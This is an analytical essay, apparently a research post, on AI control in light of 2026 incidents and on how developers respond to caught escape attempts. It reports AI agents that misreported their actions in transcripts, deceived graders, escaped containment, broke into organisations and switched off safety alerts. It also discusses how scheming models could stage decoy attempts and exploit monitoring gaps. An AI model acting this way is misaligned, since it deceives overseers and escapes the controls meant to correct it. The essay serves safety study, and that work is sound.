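The European Commission may know how long discovery took. It has confirmed that OpenAI sent it a report on the wiki, but would not say when. Nolan notes that the EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe ones. American law has no equivalent reporting requirement that covers these events.

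*D* does not include disclosure, since a developer can recognise an attempt and respond to it in private. But secrecy can delay discovery by others. The wiki's moderator could have stopped guessing in June if OpenAI had known what its agents were doing and said so. If other developers hear that agents have been leaving each other messages on a shared service, they know to search their own records for the same thing.

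### Incidents that nobody has found

OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that the company has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. The incidents in the table are therefore a small selection, and probably not a typical one, because journalists and investigators are most interested in dramatic cases. The review is also good evidence that signals can go unread for a long time. If OpenAI had to search old activity to find these incidents, its systems had recorded at least some of them before anyone understood what they were.

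Recent incidents that take a long time to discover cannot yet appear on any list, so the escape of 20 September may make discovery seem to have sped up more than it has. There may well be some improvement, because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring by then.

Suppose that agents cause ten incidents every month, and that developers find five of them within a week and the other five after four months. A list drawn up at the end of October would include all ten incidents from May but only five from September, all found within a week. Discovery would appear to have become much faster although nothing had changed. It will take until early 2027 to know whether any incident from the autumn of 2026 went undiscovered for months, as the Medicare portal incident did.

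The table also cannot give a detection rate, because that requires the number of attempts nobody found. Developers can partly estimate the rate by planting harmless imitation attempts and counting how many their staff discover. If staff find 45 out of 50, they miss about 10% of such attempts. Even if they find all 50, the true miss rate could be as high as 6%. The estimate covers only the kinds of attempt the testers thought to plant, and a capable model might choose others.

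The agents of 2026 were also easier to discover than a scheming model would be, yet they went unrecognised for weeks. OpenAI found that they wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about deceiving the automated graders, and it saw little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers.

The agents did have some success in falsifying transcripts, however. Greenblatt found that about 7% of the transcripts examined misreported some of the agent's actions, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both can be true if the monitors use a separate record, which would be worth checking. Investigators reconstructed almost everything in this chronology from the agents' writing and the logs. If a model could alter both, *D*₁ would have no upper limit, because no system would hold a signal for anyone to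 read.

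## Whether a caught attempt makes developers and governments act

Discovering an attempt lowers the risk only if somebody then does something about it. The earlier calculation, which gave a model a 10% chance of succeeding before its developer caught it, assumed that the first catch ended the game. Suppose instead that the developer stops the model after only a fraction *r* of catches and otherwise carries on exactly as before. If the model keeps trying, its chance of eventually succeeding is

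*s* / (*s* + *r* × *c*).

If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 9% chance of being caught on each attempt, its overall chance of success is 10% when the developer always stops after a catch. That rises to 36% if only one catch in five makes the developer stop, and to 53% if only one in ten does. In the last case, the developer would have to catch 90% of attempts instead of 9% to return the risk to 10%. This calculation somewhat overstates the risk, because a developer that carries on can still learn from what it caught.

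### Deploying with a promise to stop

A catch-then-shut-down plan sets *r* to 1. Greenblatt and Shlegeris ask themselves why a developer that would refuse to use a scheming model would deploy one that might be scheming.

A developer may deploy a model that could be scheming partly because it thinks scheming is unlikely. If it estimates a 10% chance that the model is a schemer, and a schemer would have a 10% chance of succeeding before being caught, deployment carries a 1% risk of disaster and a 9% chance of a catch. If it estimates a 25% chance of scheming, the risk of disaster is 2.5%. Some people would find either risk unacceptable, but a company that expects large benefits from the model, or fears a more careless competitor, might accept a 1% risk.

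Redwood Research also counts catching a misaligned model as a possible benefit, partly because the evidence might make international cooperation or strong domestic policy more likely. But if no government or rival company would change course, the developer gets much less in return for taking the 1% risk.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris want companies to commit to the plan before they catch anything. They admit that "stop deploying a model that has tried to escape" sounds like an absurdly weak request, but they make it for two reasons. A company that has prepared for a shutdown can carry it out faster, and many people will strongly oppose a shutdown when the time comes. For example, a bank that runs its customer service on the model may have a contract that penalises the developer for every hour the model is unavailable. The developer could write an exception into that contract beforehand, allowing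 it to disable the model if it finds evidence of an escape attempt.

An early promise is also easier to make. Before a model is caught, everyone in the company can hope they will never have to act on it. Afterwards, they know which product they would lose and how much money it earns. Knowing this makes an early promise easy to break, unless somebody outside the company can enforce it.

Redwood Research describes one arrangement that would make a developer act on a caught attempt. A regulator would require the company to show, before each deployment, that the total risk of catastrophe was below some limit, such as 2%. As part of its case for safety, the company could commit to stopping if it found strong evidence of scheming. After a catch, it would have to stop and apply again with an argument that took the scheming into account.

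### Shlegeris's doubts and his minimum policy

Shlegeris has become less confident that companies would stop deploying a model after catching it misbehaving. In August 2024, he argued that catching a model trying to escape might not persuade its developer to withdraw it. In 2025, he treated continued deployment as a case that safety researchers have to plan for.

He allows that if other developers are running dangerous models, a responsible company might decide that continuing to use a known schemer, carefully, would reduce the total risk. But he also thinks a company might carry on without a good reason, though it would perhaps spend a much larger share of its resources on the problem. His pessimism partly reflects a change in politics. When Redwood Research began this work in mid-2023, governments seemed somewhat willing to regulate, and companies were talking semi-seriously about submitting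 strong safety arguments to outside reviewers before deployment. He now thinks companies are less likely to produce reliable arguments of that kind.

Redwood Research nevertheless sets out what it considers the bare minimum for a reasonable company. The policy applies when the company first finds evidence that a production model is scheming, such as a serious attempt to escape or to sabotage research during normal use. The company would then have to do the following:

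- disclose the finding publicly;
- halt virtually all use of every model of similar or greater capability;
- bring such a model back, even for internal use, only if an independent group with expertise in AI safety believes that deploying it is the company's best way to reduce risk.

The company would also have to publish its reasons and the names of the independent group's members before the model came back.

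The halt has to cover other models because a company tends to train its models in similar ways. If one of them schemes, another that has behaved well so far may be scheming too. The company needs outside approval even if it believes it has found the cause and removed it from a new model. This precaution is sensible because a company that has just lost its best model badly wants to believe the fix worked. Shlegeris guesses that companies that deploy known schemers won't be this responsible.

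No incident in 2026 clearly met the condition that triggers this policy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score, and they were in an evaluation rather than normal use. The year's incidents therefore show how companies respond to serious misconduct short of proven scheming. Proof of scheming would be more alarming and might produce a stronger response, but a company might resist harder if the policy required it to switch off every model its revenue depended on.

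### What OpenAI stopped

In response to the July attack, OpenAI immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. The company restored a more restricted way of executing code "fairly quickly", then decided case by case which work could resume.

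The two-week training pause was narrower, covering reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to deploy. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did some work on Astra that met the new security rules. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority when it moved paused work to more secure systems.

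OpenAI reports that these measures caused great expense and delays to frontier research, and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. The company gave two reasons for slowing down, the attack and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability, so nobody can tell from this whether the attack alone would have led to the same pause. OpenAI released Astra in September.

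OpenAI paused again that month. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed, on 25 September, that it was reviewing several incidents on federal government websites. The Straits Times links the pause to the escape of 20 September. Both may have contributed. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

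Training resumed on 1 October, about six days after the announcement. OpenAI had cut the training systems off from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out of them. According to The Straits Times, the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use, so the exercise also helped people outside the company.

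No independent group had to approve this restart. OpenAI had promised to resume when it was itself confident. In their pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found gaps, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every gap that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The two incidents in which agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring happened on 3 and 6 October, two and five days after the restart. Those agents were doing ordinary work for staff, so isolating the training systems more strictly might not have stopped them. A company can make it much harder for a model to reach the internet without making it less inclined to get round a safeguard.

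OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to withdrawing a model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the halt to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

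Customers never got that model, but they could still use the original GPT-6 Astra, and they got GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, on 17 November. OpenAI's staff were using another model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, when one of its agents switched off safety alerts on 3 October. Shlegeris's policy might have required halting Sol too, depending on how close its capability was to Astra's.

An earlier, smaller case followed the same course. In July, OpenAI described an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. During limited use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. They paused access, wrote new tests based on what they had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring.

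OpenAI therefore usually responds to a caught attempt by pausing, repairing and resuming. This makes sense for a model that is careless or too eager to finish its task. It is riskier for a scheming model, because one that has learned to hide its aims better would also pass the new tests.

### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's record shows how easily a company can change its own commitments. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge would have mattered most in that situation, because competition makes pausing hardest for a company without a lead.

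Anthropic stopped some work after it discovered that its models had broken into three organisations. It announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It did not withdraw the Claude models its customers were using.

In an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed the company's longest announced delay. It had postponed pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety, security and related teams, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic would extend the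 delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and suspended the public release of new frontier models, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most advanced lines.

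Amodei insists that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred caused the six-week delay, which he describes as proactive (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If he is right, the longest planned stop of the year was not a direct response to catching a misaligned model. The summer's incidents may still have contributed indirectly, by making Anthropic's leaders more worried about the next generation of models or by making a delay easier to defend to investors.

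Outsiders cannot verify much of this. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It accepts that the company postponed something, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk.

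Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice if that belief is wrong. The promise is also looser than a catch-then-shut-down plan, which requires the company to stop if it makes a particular discovery. Anthropic could make the same discovery, conclude that it could fix the problem, and carry on without breaking Amodei's promise.

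### The accord and the proposals that followed it

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and is not enforceable in court. It did not stop any training runs or withdraw any models.

The accord may still have helped spread a useful practice. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it advocated steps similar to Anthropic's earlier promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Such evaluators could tell the public whether a company had really stopped after a catch. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

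In November, leaders of both companies proposed going further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested on 22 November that developers agree not to pass a common limit on capability until they can monitor their models better. One of the measures of capability he suggested is how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the average prediction error fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4.

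A measure like this would also help with Shlegeris's policy, because halting all models of "similar capability" requires deciding which models those are. But each company tests its models on different data, and later training can make a model far more capable without changing this score. A company that wanted to keep a model running could choose the measure that made that model look least like the one it had caught. Pachocki therefore wants developers to combine several measures and agree on common standards.

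Two days later, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported on Axios interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees described unreleased models that were more capable and harder to control. Options under discussion included keeping future models inside the labs and stopping the training of more advanced ones, but neither company had announced a general halt.

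Keeping a model inside the laboratory would not help the plan much on its own, because a scheming model could do serious harm there too. Shlegeris's policy therefore covers internal use.

In his essay, Amodei calls for federal legislation based on five principles, including mandatory testing and a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period, but Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. According to UA.News, he would also require companies to report serious incidents publicly and let a regulator ban the release of models that are too dangerous.

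These were still proposals at the start of December. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the states had so far led AI regulation, while Washington debated whether federal law should override state law. The two main federal responses to the 2026 incidents, the accord and October's guidance on control incidents, were voluntary.

### How the stops compare with the minimum policy

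| Step in 2026 | Length of the stop | What continued | Did it follow a caught act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Smaller training runs, evaluations and public products | Yes, along with new evidence about Astra's capability |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | About six days from the announcement | Public products | Yes |
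| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No public release; a successor followed after 50 days | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | It followed internal safety concerns |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Public products | Yes |
| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Smaller research and updates to existing models | No, according to Amodei |
| Companies sign the White House accord | Nothing stopped | All training and deployment | Not directly |

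The companies did best on disclosure, although some of it came late. They never halted every model of similar capability, and they decided for themselves when to resume, so they have little practice at letting anyone else make that decision. Nobody had proved scheming, so the companies might still follow Shlegeris's policy if its condition were met.

The stops were also short given how fast models are improving. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 3% in six days, 7% in two weeks and 23% in six weeks. A stop delays progress by its full length only if every leading developer stops at once.

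A company that stops alone gives up much of its lead. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company could lose far more than that by permanently withdrawing a leading model, and no company in 2026 had to decide whether to accept such a loss over a model its customers were already using.

### Whether larger failures would do more

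In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that control might make matters worse if developers are failing at alignment. Control measures stop the attempts of fairly weak models early, when there is little for people to notice. Without those measures, some attempts would grow into moderately large warning shots, meaning failures that are survivable but too serious to ignore. Kulveit thinks the rest of society would usually defeat a weak model anyway, since governments, for example, are hard to overthrow. The control measures would then have prevented the warning shot without stopping a later, stronger model from taking over.

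His argument assumes that companies would respond poorly to a quiet catch. He expects them to announce vaguely that their safety systems worked as designed, because publishing the alarming details would threaten a company's survival.

Stopping an escape attempt can lower or raise the total risk, depending on the probabilities. Suppose a weak model escapes, with a 1% chance that people never regain control. If they do regain it, the scare leads to effective action 60% of the time. Without effective action, a stronger model later has a 30% chance of taking over. The total risk is 1% + (99% × 40% × 30%), or about 13%. Now suppose control measures stop the first attempt, but a quiet catch leads to effective action only 10% of the time. The risk is then 90% × 30%, or 27%, about twice as high as without the control measures.

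If the escape would have been no more persuasive than the catch, the risk without control is about 28%, slightly more than the risk with it. If control also halves the later model's chance of taking over, the risk with control falls to 13.5%, about the same as in the version where the escape frightened people into acting. None of these figures includes the harm an escaped model might do to people along the way.

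Greenblatt took the worry seriously but doubted that control does more harm than good. He would be surprised if the best way to get evidence of misalignment were to avoid looking for it. His main reply was that most dangerous attempts would be no more persuasive as evidence if they succeeded. A company that catches a model trying to start an unmonitored copy of itself has much the same evidence as one that finds the copy already running. The same is true when a model sabotages safety research. Outsiders would never see either of these, so without control, probably nobody would catch the model.

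He made an exception for escapes, because an escaped model might do damage in public. But he doubted that a model would be strong enough to escape and cause obvious harm yet far too weak to have a real chance of taking over. He expected models to avoid killing people until they had a plausible chance of succeeding. He also thought control had value beyond the evidence it produces, because it can prevent some takeovers directly and buy time for alignment research.

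Kulveit answered that a great deal depends on whether only one company's safety team has the evidence or the public has seen it too. He did not expect the company to shut its model down. He compared this with aviation, where governments acted on problems that specialists already understood only after people died. He also expected incidents of every size, because seeking power secretly is harder than seeking it openly and even clever models will make mistakes. Control would remove the smaller incidents and leave those caused by models that are better at hiding.

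His own example was Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that unsettled users in 2023. Under proper control, Sydney might never have become public. Greenblatt replied that Sydney had done little to make society respond. The example does seem weak, since AI development continued much as before even though the episode was strange and widely publicised.

Another participant objected that it would be wrong to let people walk into a medium-sized catastrophe because it might teach them something. Kulveit said he wasn't recommending that anyone create warning shots. But a developer that accepted his argument would still face an uncomfortable choice about whether to install a safeguard it knew would protect people in the short term.

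The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne make a more general version of the argument using the example of a climber. Equipment that prevents slips near the ground lets the climber get high enough for a fall to be fatal. The argument works only if the climber will fall sooner or later, so that protection only postpones the fall. In the AI version, safety measures delay a serious failure without preventing it, while developers keep making models more powerful. If developers use the delay to solve alignment, or stop making models more powerful, early protection is good. Kulveit's argument also depends on a small fall frightening the climber more than a near miss would.

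### What the 2026 record supports

OpenAI's responses to two incidents give Kulveit some support. After responders found an internal break-in on 5 July, the company resumed cybersecurity evaluations within two days. When it learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it paused a large part of its frontier research. The second discovery was more serious in several ways, so the outside victim can't explain the whole difference. But it probably mattered that OpenAI could no longer treat the problem as an internal fault.

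The episode also helps his argument because of where control was weak. If OpenAI's new monitoring had been running in July and worked as the company claims, responders might have stopped the agents before the breach. Hugging Face would then have had nothing to report, and OpenAI might have treated the episode as another fault to patch.

Kulveit was also right to expect companies to be reluctant to publish. OpenAI confirmed the takeover of the German wiki only after Reuters reported it. According to KTVU, Google disclosed only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal that Gemini had hacked three companies.

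Other events support Greenblatt's view. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over behaviour that an outsider would hardly have noticed, and if Amodei's account is right, Anthropic delayed a training run without any incident. The escape of 20 September gave a model only limited internet access, yet it seems to have contributed to a pause in training OpenAI's most capable models. Companies can evidently act on small warnings, at least when acting delays them by only days or weeks.

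There is much less evidence about how people would respond to a moderately large failure, because none occurred. Agents stole credentials, copied private code and broke into several organisations, which then had to investigate and repair their systems, but the harm was limited. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI's agents found keys giving access to data at the US Department of Education, but in the end collected only public information. The department had found no sign of any effect on its website or databases. An incident that closed hospitals or killed people might lead to binding law within weeks, or to a hurried law that missed the main danger, and the events of 2026 don't show which would happen.

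Kulveit's objection is strongest against catches that stay secret, but a company can make a small catch public without letting it grow into a disaster. Shlegeris's minimum policy starts with disclosure for much the same reason. Disclosure would raise *r* if governments, customers or other developers responded to it. The October incidents come closest to testing this, because OpenAI published a frank account of agents weakening its safeguards even though no outsider had been harmed. The company tightened its automatic reviewer and prepared further tests, and four weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

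## What a developer gains from each catch if it keeps the model running

A developer that keeps using a model after catching it can still use each catch to make the model's next attempt less likely to succeed. Redwood Research calls this few-shot catastrophe prevention, because the developer has only a few examples to learn from. Greenblatt and Shlegeris describe this situation as "a really scary position to be in" and say that ideally the law would stop companies from deploying known schemers, at least without outside permission.

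A real attempt shows which weaknesses the model used, perhaps including software flaws it had never disclosed. It also shows what this model's attempts look like. Before a catch, people designing safeguards have to assume that the model will use the best attack available, but its actual attempts may be much less effective. Investigators can also see how close the attempt came to succeeding. An attempt that several safeguards would each have stopped is less worrying than one that only a single weak check happened to stop.

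One catch may also lead to others. After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services by a similar route. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI's monitoring had rated some of them as less serious than expected. OpenAI had also mistaken some attempts for failures because the agent did not get the information it requested, even though its requests had reached the outside service.

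### How the risk of repeated attempts adds up

Suppose a scheming model has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, and its developer catches it the other 99% of the time. If the developer keeps running the model without improving anything, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Redwood Research considers this unacceptable and concludes that control alone is not enough for a developer that intends to keep running the model.

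If each catch halves the model's remaining chance of success, the risk is much smaller:

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%.

The exact figure is just under 2%, because the model only gets a second attempt if the first one fails.

A developer may not be able to halve the chance of success after every catch. If each catch cuts it by only a tenth, and the first attempt has a 1% chance, the total chance that any attempt succeeds is still just under 10%. In general, if the first attempt has a chance *s* of succeeding and each catch leaves a fraction *f* of the previous chance, the total cannot exceed *s* / (1 − *f*), however many attempts the model makes.

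| Effect of each catch on the chance of success | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| No effect | 63% |
| Removes a hundredth | 47% |
| Removes a tenth | Just under 10% |
| Removes half | Just under 2% |

The last two results depend on the improvement continuing. Suppose each catch halves the chance of success until it reaches 0.1%, where it stays. The total over 100 attempts is then about 11%, nearly all of it from attempts made after the improvement stops. Real safeguards may well have a limit like this, because a developer can't learn about a weakness from attempts that don't involve it.

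Redwood Research points out that a model that attacks often is likely to expose itself early. If it makes 1,000 attempts spread evenly over a deployment, and people carefully check everything it does in the first 0.25% of that time, they have a 92% chance of encountering at least one attempt, though they might not recognise it. If it makes only 100 attempts, the chance falls to 22%.

### How a catch can lower the estimated risk

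Redwood Research gives an example in which a developer discovers that its model is scheming and concludes that the risk has gone down.

Before training a model, the developer thinks there is a 25% chance that it will scheme and a 10% chance that it will ever escape if it does. The overall risk is therefore 25% × 10%, or 2.5%.

The developer then catches the model trying to escape, so the probability of scheming rises to 100%. But the developer investigates and finds that several safeguards would each have stopped the attempt, and it sees no sign that the human testers had overlooked better ways to attack. After also strengthening its safeguards, the developer now puts the chance of a later escape at 2%, so the overall risk is 100% × 2%, or 2%.

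The result depends on how likely the developer thought scheming was at the start. If it had put the chance at 10%, the original risk would have been 1%, and the same catch would have doubled it to 2%. A developer that was confident its model wasn't scheming has to learn much more from a catch before the risk falls.

Most of the improvement in the example comes from reassurance. Before the catch, the developer thought a scheming model had a 5% chance of escaping before being caught. After studying the attempt, it estimates the chance of an escape before the next catch at 2% with the old safeguards and 1% with the new ones. If the reassurance was mistaken and the new safeguards only halved the original 5%, the chance would be 2.5%. The overall risk in the example is twice the chance of an escape before the next catch, so at the same ratio it would be about 5%, double the overall risk before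 the catch.

Redwood Research calls its story optimistic. The investigation could instead reveal that the model had come far too close to escaping, in which case the developer should shut it down.

### Shlegeris's estimate of the remaining risk

In Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, Shlegeris writes the chance of avoiding an acute failure as a product:

P(safety) = *P*₀ × *P*₁ × *P*₂ × …

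Here *P*₀ is the chance that a developer with no earlier examples catches an attempt before one succeeds, *P*₁ is the chance with one example, and so on. If each catch halves the remaining risk, the product is 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9975 × …, or about 0.98. The formula helps organise the question, but the answer depends on how quickly the later terms approach 1, which nobody has measured for a scheming model.

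Shlegeris suspects that continuing to use the model, with mostly the same safeguards, would add only one to five times the risk the developer ran before the first catch. If that risk was 1%, continued use would add another 1% to 5%. This estimate is a judgement, although he has seen preliminary experiments in which a single real example substantially improved a detector.

In terms of the earlier arithmetic, if every catch removes the same fraction of the remaining chance, an added risk equal to the original means that each catch removes half, and an added risk five times the original means that each removes a sixth. If each catch removed only a tenth, continued use would add roughly nine times the original risk, well outside his range.

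The estimate also implies more risk than the earlier example, in which a scheming model had a 5% chance of escaping before the first catch and continued use added 2%. Under Shlegeris's range, continued use would add 5% to 25%, so the catch would have raised the developer's overall risk from 2.5% to at least 5%.

He also thinks 10 to 1,000 caught attempts would probably be enough data to deal with most of the risk from escapes. A developer could not safely wait for 1,000 real attempts if each had a 1% chance of success, so most of the improvement has to come early. The developer may be able to get many of the examples by recreating one real attempt in different forms.

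A schemer might also attack very rarely, which would keep the total risk low. But if it learned that its developer had caught it, it might attack more often or hide more carefully. In a later review of the 2024 essay, Shlegeris wrote that he basically stood by it but was a little sad that so little research had followed. His numbers are therefore still educated guesses.

### Whether the repairs work

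OpenAI had some success with the long-running internal model that it paused and later restored. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity, including an unsuccessful attempt to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access.

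Part of the repair addressed a cause of the misalignment. The model had been worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training it to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This would not help with a schemer, which remembers its instructions and hides that it is disobeying them.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it discovered that other agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its monitoring of agents' reasoning did not yet cover the research runs behind that attack. A developer can learn a lot from one catch and still be exposed wherever it hasn't applied the lesson.

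OpenAI later tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded attack. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment, well before the breach. That is a large improvement against this attack, but a replay can't show how well the system would detect a different one.

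*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades OpenAI made after the July attack were not enough to prevent an escape in September. The new monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the agent had already reached the internet through a gap in the network restrictions.

These repairs fit the idea that developers learn from catches, but we can't tell from them whether each catch removes half of the remaining risk or a tenth. The incidents involved different models and tasks, and nobody knows how many attempts went unnoticed. OpenAI was also repairing safeguards against agents that were trying to finish a task. A scheming model would have more reason to study the repairs and look for gaps.

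### Faked attempts

A scheming model might stage a clumsy escape attempt in order to be caught. Redwood Research worries that this could give the developer a false sense of security or lead it to focus on the less effective safeguards. In the example where the risk fell to 2%, most of the improvement came from studying one attempt that never came close to succeeding, and a staged attempt could provide the same reassurance.

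Staging a decoy attempt is risky for the model, however, because it reveals that the model is scheming. If the developer plans to shut the model down once it is caught, the model will probably lose its chance to make a real attempt. Decoys are therefore a bigger problem when the model expects the developer to keep running it after a catch.

Redwood Research thinks decoys are very unlikely to be a good strategy against a developer that accounts for them. The model still has to make a serious attempt eventually, and the developer can prepare for that by continuing to run control evaluations. The developer should keep any safeguard that these evaluations show is necessary, even if no caught attempt has come close to testing it.

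A developer could draw the wrong lesson from the attempts it catches, even if every attempt were genuine, because its safeguards catch some kinds more often than others. Suppose a model makes equal numbers of crude and subtle attempts, and the developer catches 99% of the crude ones but only half of the subtle ones. About two thirds of the attempts it catches will be crude, while 98% of those it misses will be subtle. If it improves its safeguards by studying only the caught attempts, it will spend most of its effort on crude attempts, which it already catches almost every time.

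### When a new model replaces the old one

Developers often respond to misbehaviour by training a new version of the model, and what they learned about the old model's habits may not apply to the new one. After September's escape, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved. According to Mediafax, the company planned a fresh run with additional alignment measures and tests.

Shlegeris considers a company that catches its models trying to escape, attempts a fix without a particularly principled strategy, and trains a new model. He thinks a reasonable observer would still put the chance that the new model is scheming at about 60%. This estimate is another judgement, but it helps explain why his minimum policy requires outside approval even for a model the company believes it has repaired.

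Applying that figure to the earlier example shows why replacing a known schemer is not always safer than keeping it. If everything the developer learned still applies, a scheming replacement has a 2% chance of escaping, so the overall risk is 60% × 2%, or 1.2%, compared with 2% for keeping the old model. But if none of it applies and the chance of escape returns to 10%, the overall risk is 6%.

Only some of these gains would probably carry over to a new model. A repaired software flaw stays repaired whichever model the company runs, but a detector trained on one model's attempts may do badly on another's. The new model is also likely to be more capable, and it may not need the flaws that were repaired.

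### Safeguards that fail together

If a developer finds that several safeguards would each have stopped an attempt, it has good reason to feel safer, unless a weakness they share lets the next attempt get past all of them.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme example. If ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single safeguard.

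Whether safeguards fail independently makes a large difference even when there are only two. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attempts. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attempts get past both, which matches the 99% catch rate in the earlier arithmetic. But if the second monitor misses half of the attempts that the first one misses, 5% get through. Even if each catch halves the remaining chance of success, the total risk is nearly 10%, compared with 2% when the mistakes are independent.

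Dung and Mai examined whether each of seven methods of aligning AI systems was vulnerable to seven general problems, such as early deception or a sudden jump in capability. Three relatively cheap methods shared almost all of their weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. The two methods with the fewest weaknesses were expensive or reduced performance, which makes them less attractive to a company racing its competitors. Competition could therefore push developers towards methods that fail under the same conditions.

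Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they describe it as highly exploratory. It leaves out monitoring and control, so it isn't evidence that the safeguards used to catch models share the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai consider those safeguards promising additions because they work so differently from training.

Some evidence from software engineering suggests that separate checks can fail on the same cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had written independently to the same specification often failed on the same inputs. Nogueira and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave 224 programming problems to twelve AI models. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their mistakes had been independent. Their study has not yet been peer reviewed, and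 it covers ordinary programming errors rather than sabotage detection.

Scheming could make the problem much worse, because a model checking the work might fail on purpose. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that if one copy of a model is scheming, the copy that reviews its work probably is too.

In September, OpenAI's restricted environment failed to contain a model, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed during the incident. Monitoring worked better, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived, but the run continued for about two and a half hours.

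OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should be enough to prevent the same kind of escape, according to Mediafax. It has also built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system doesn't rely on each research project having a working switch, but someone still has to decide to give the order.

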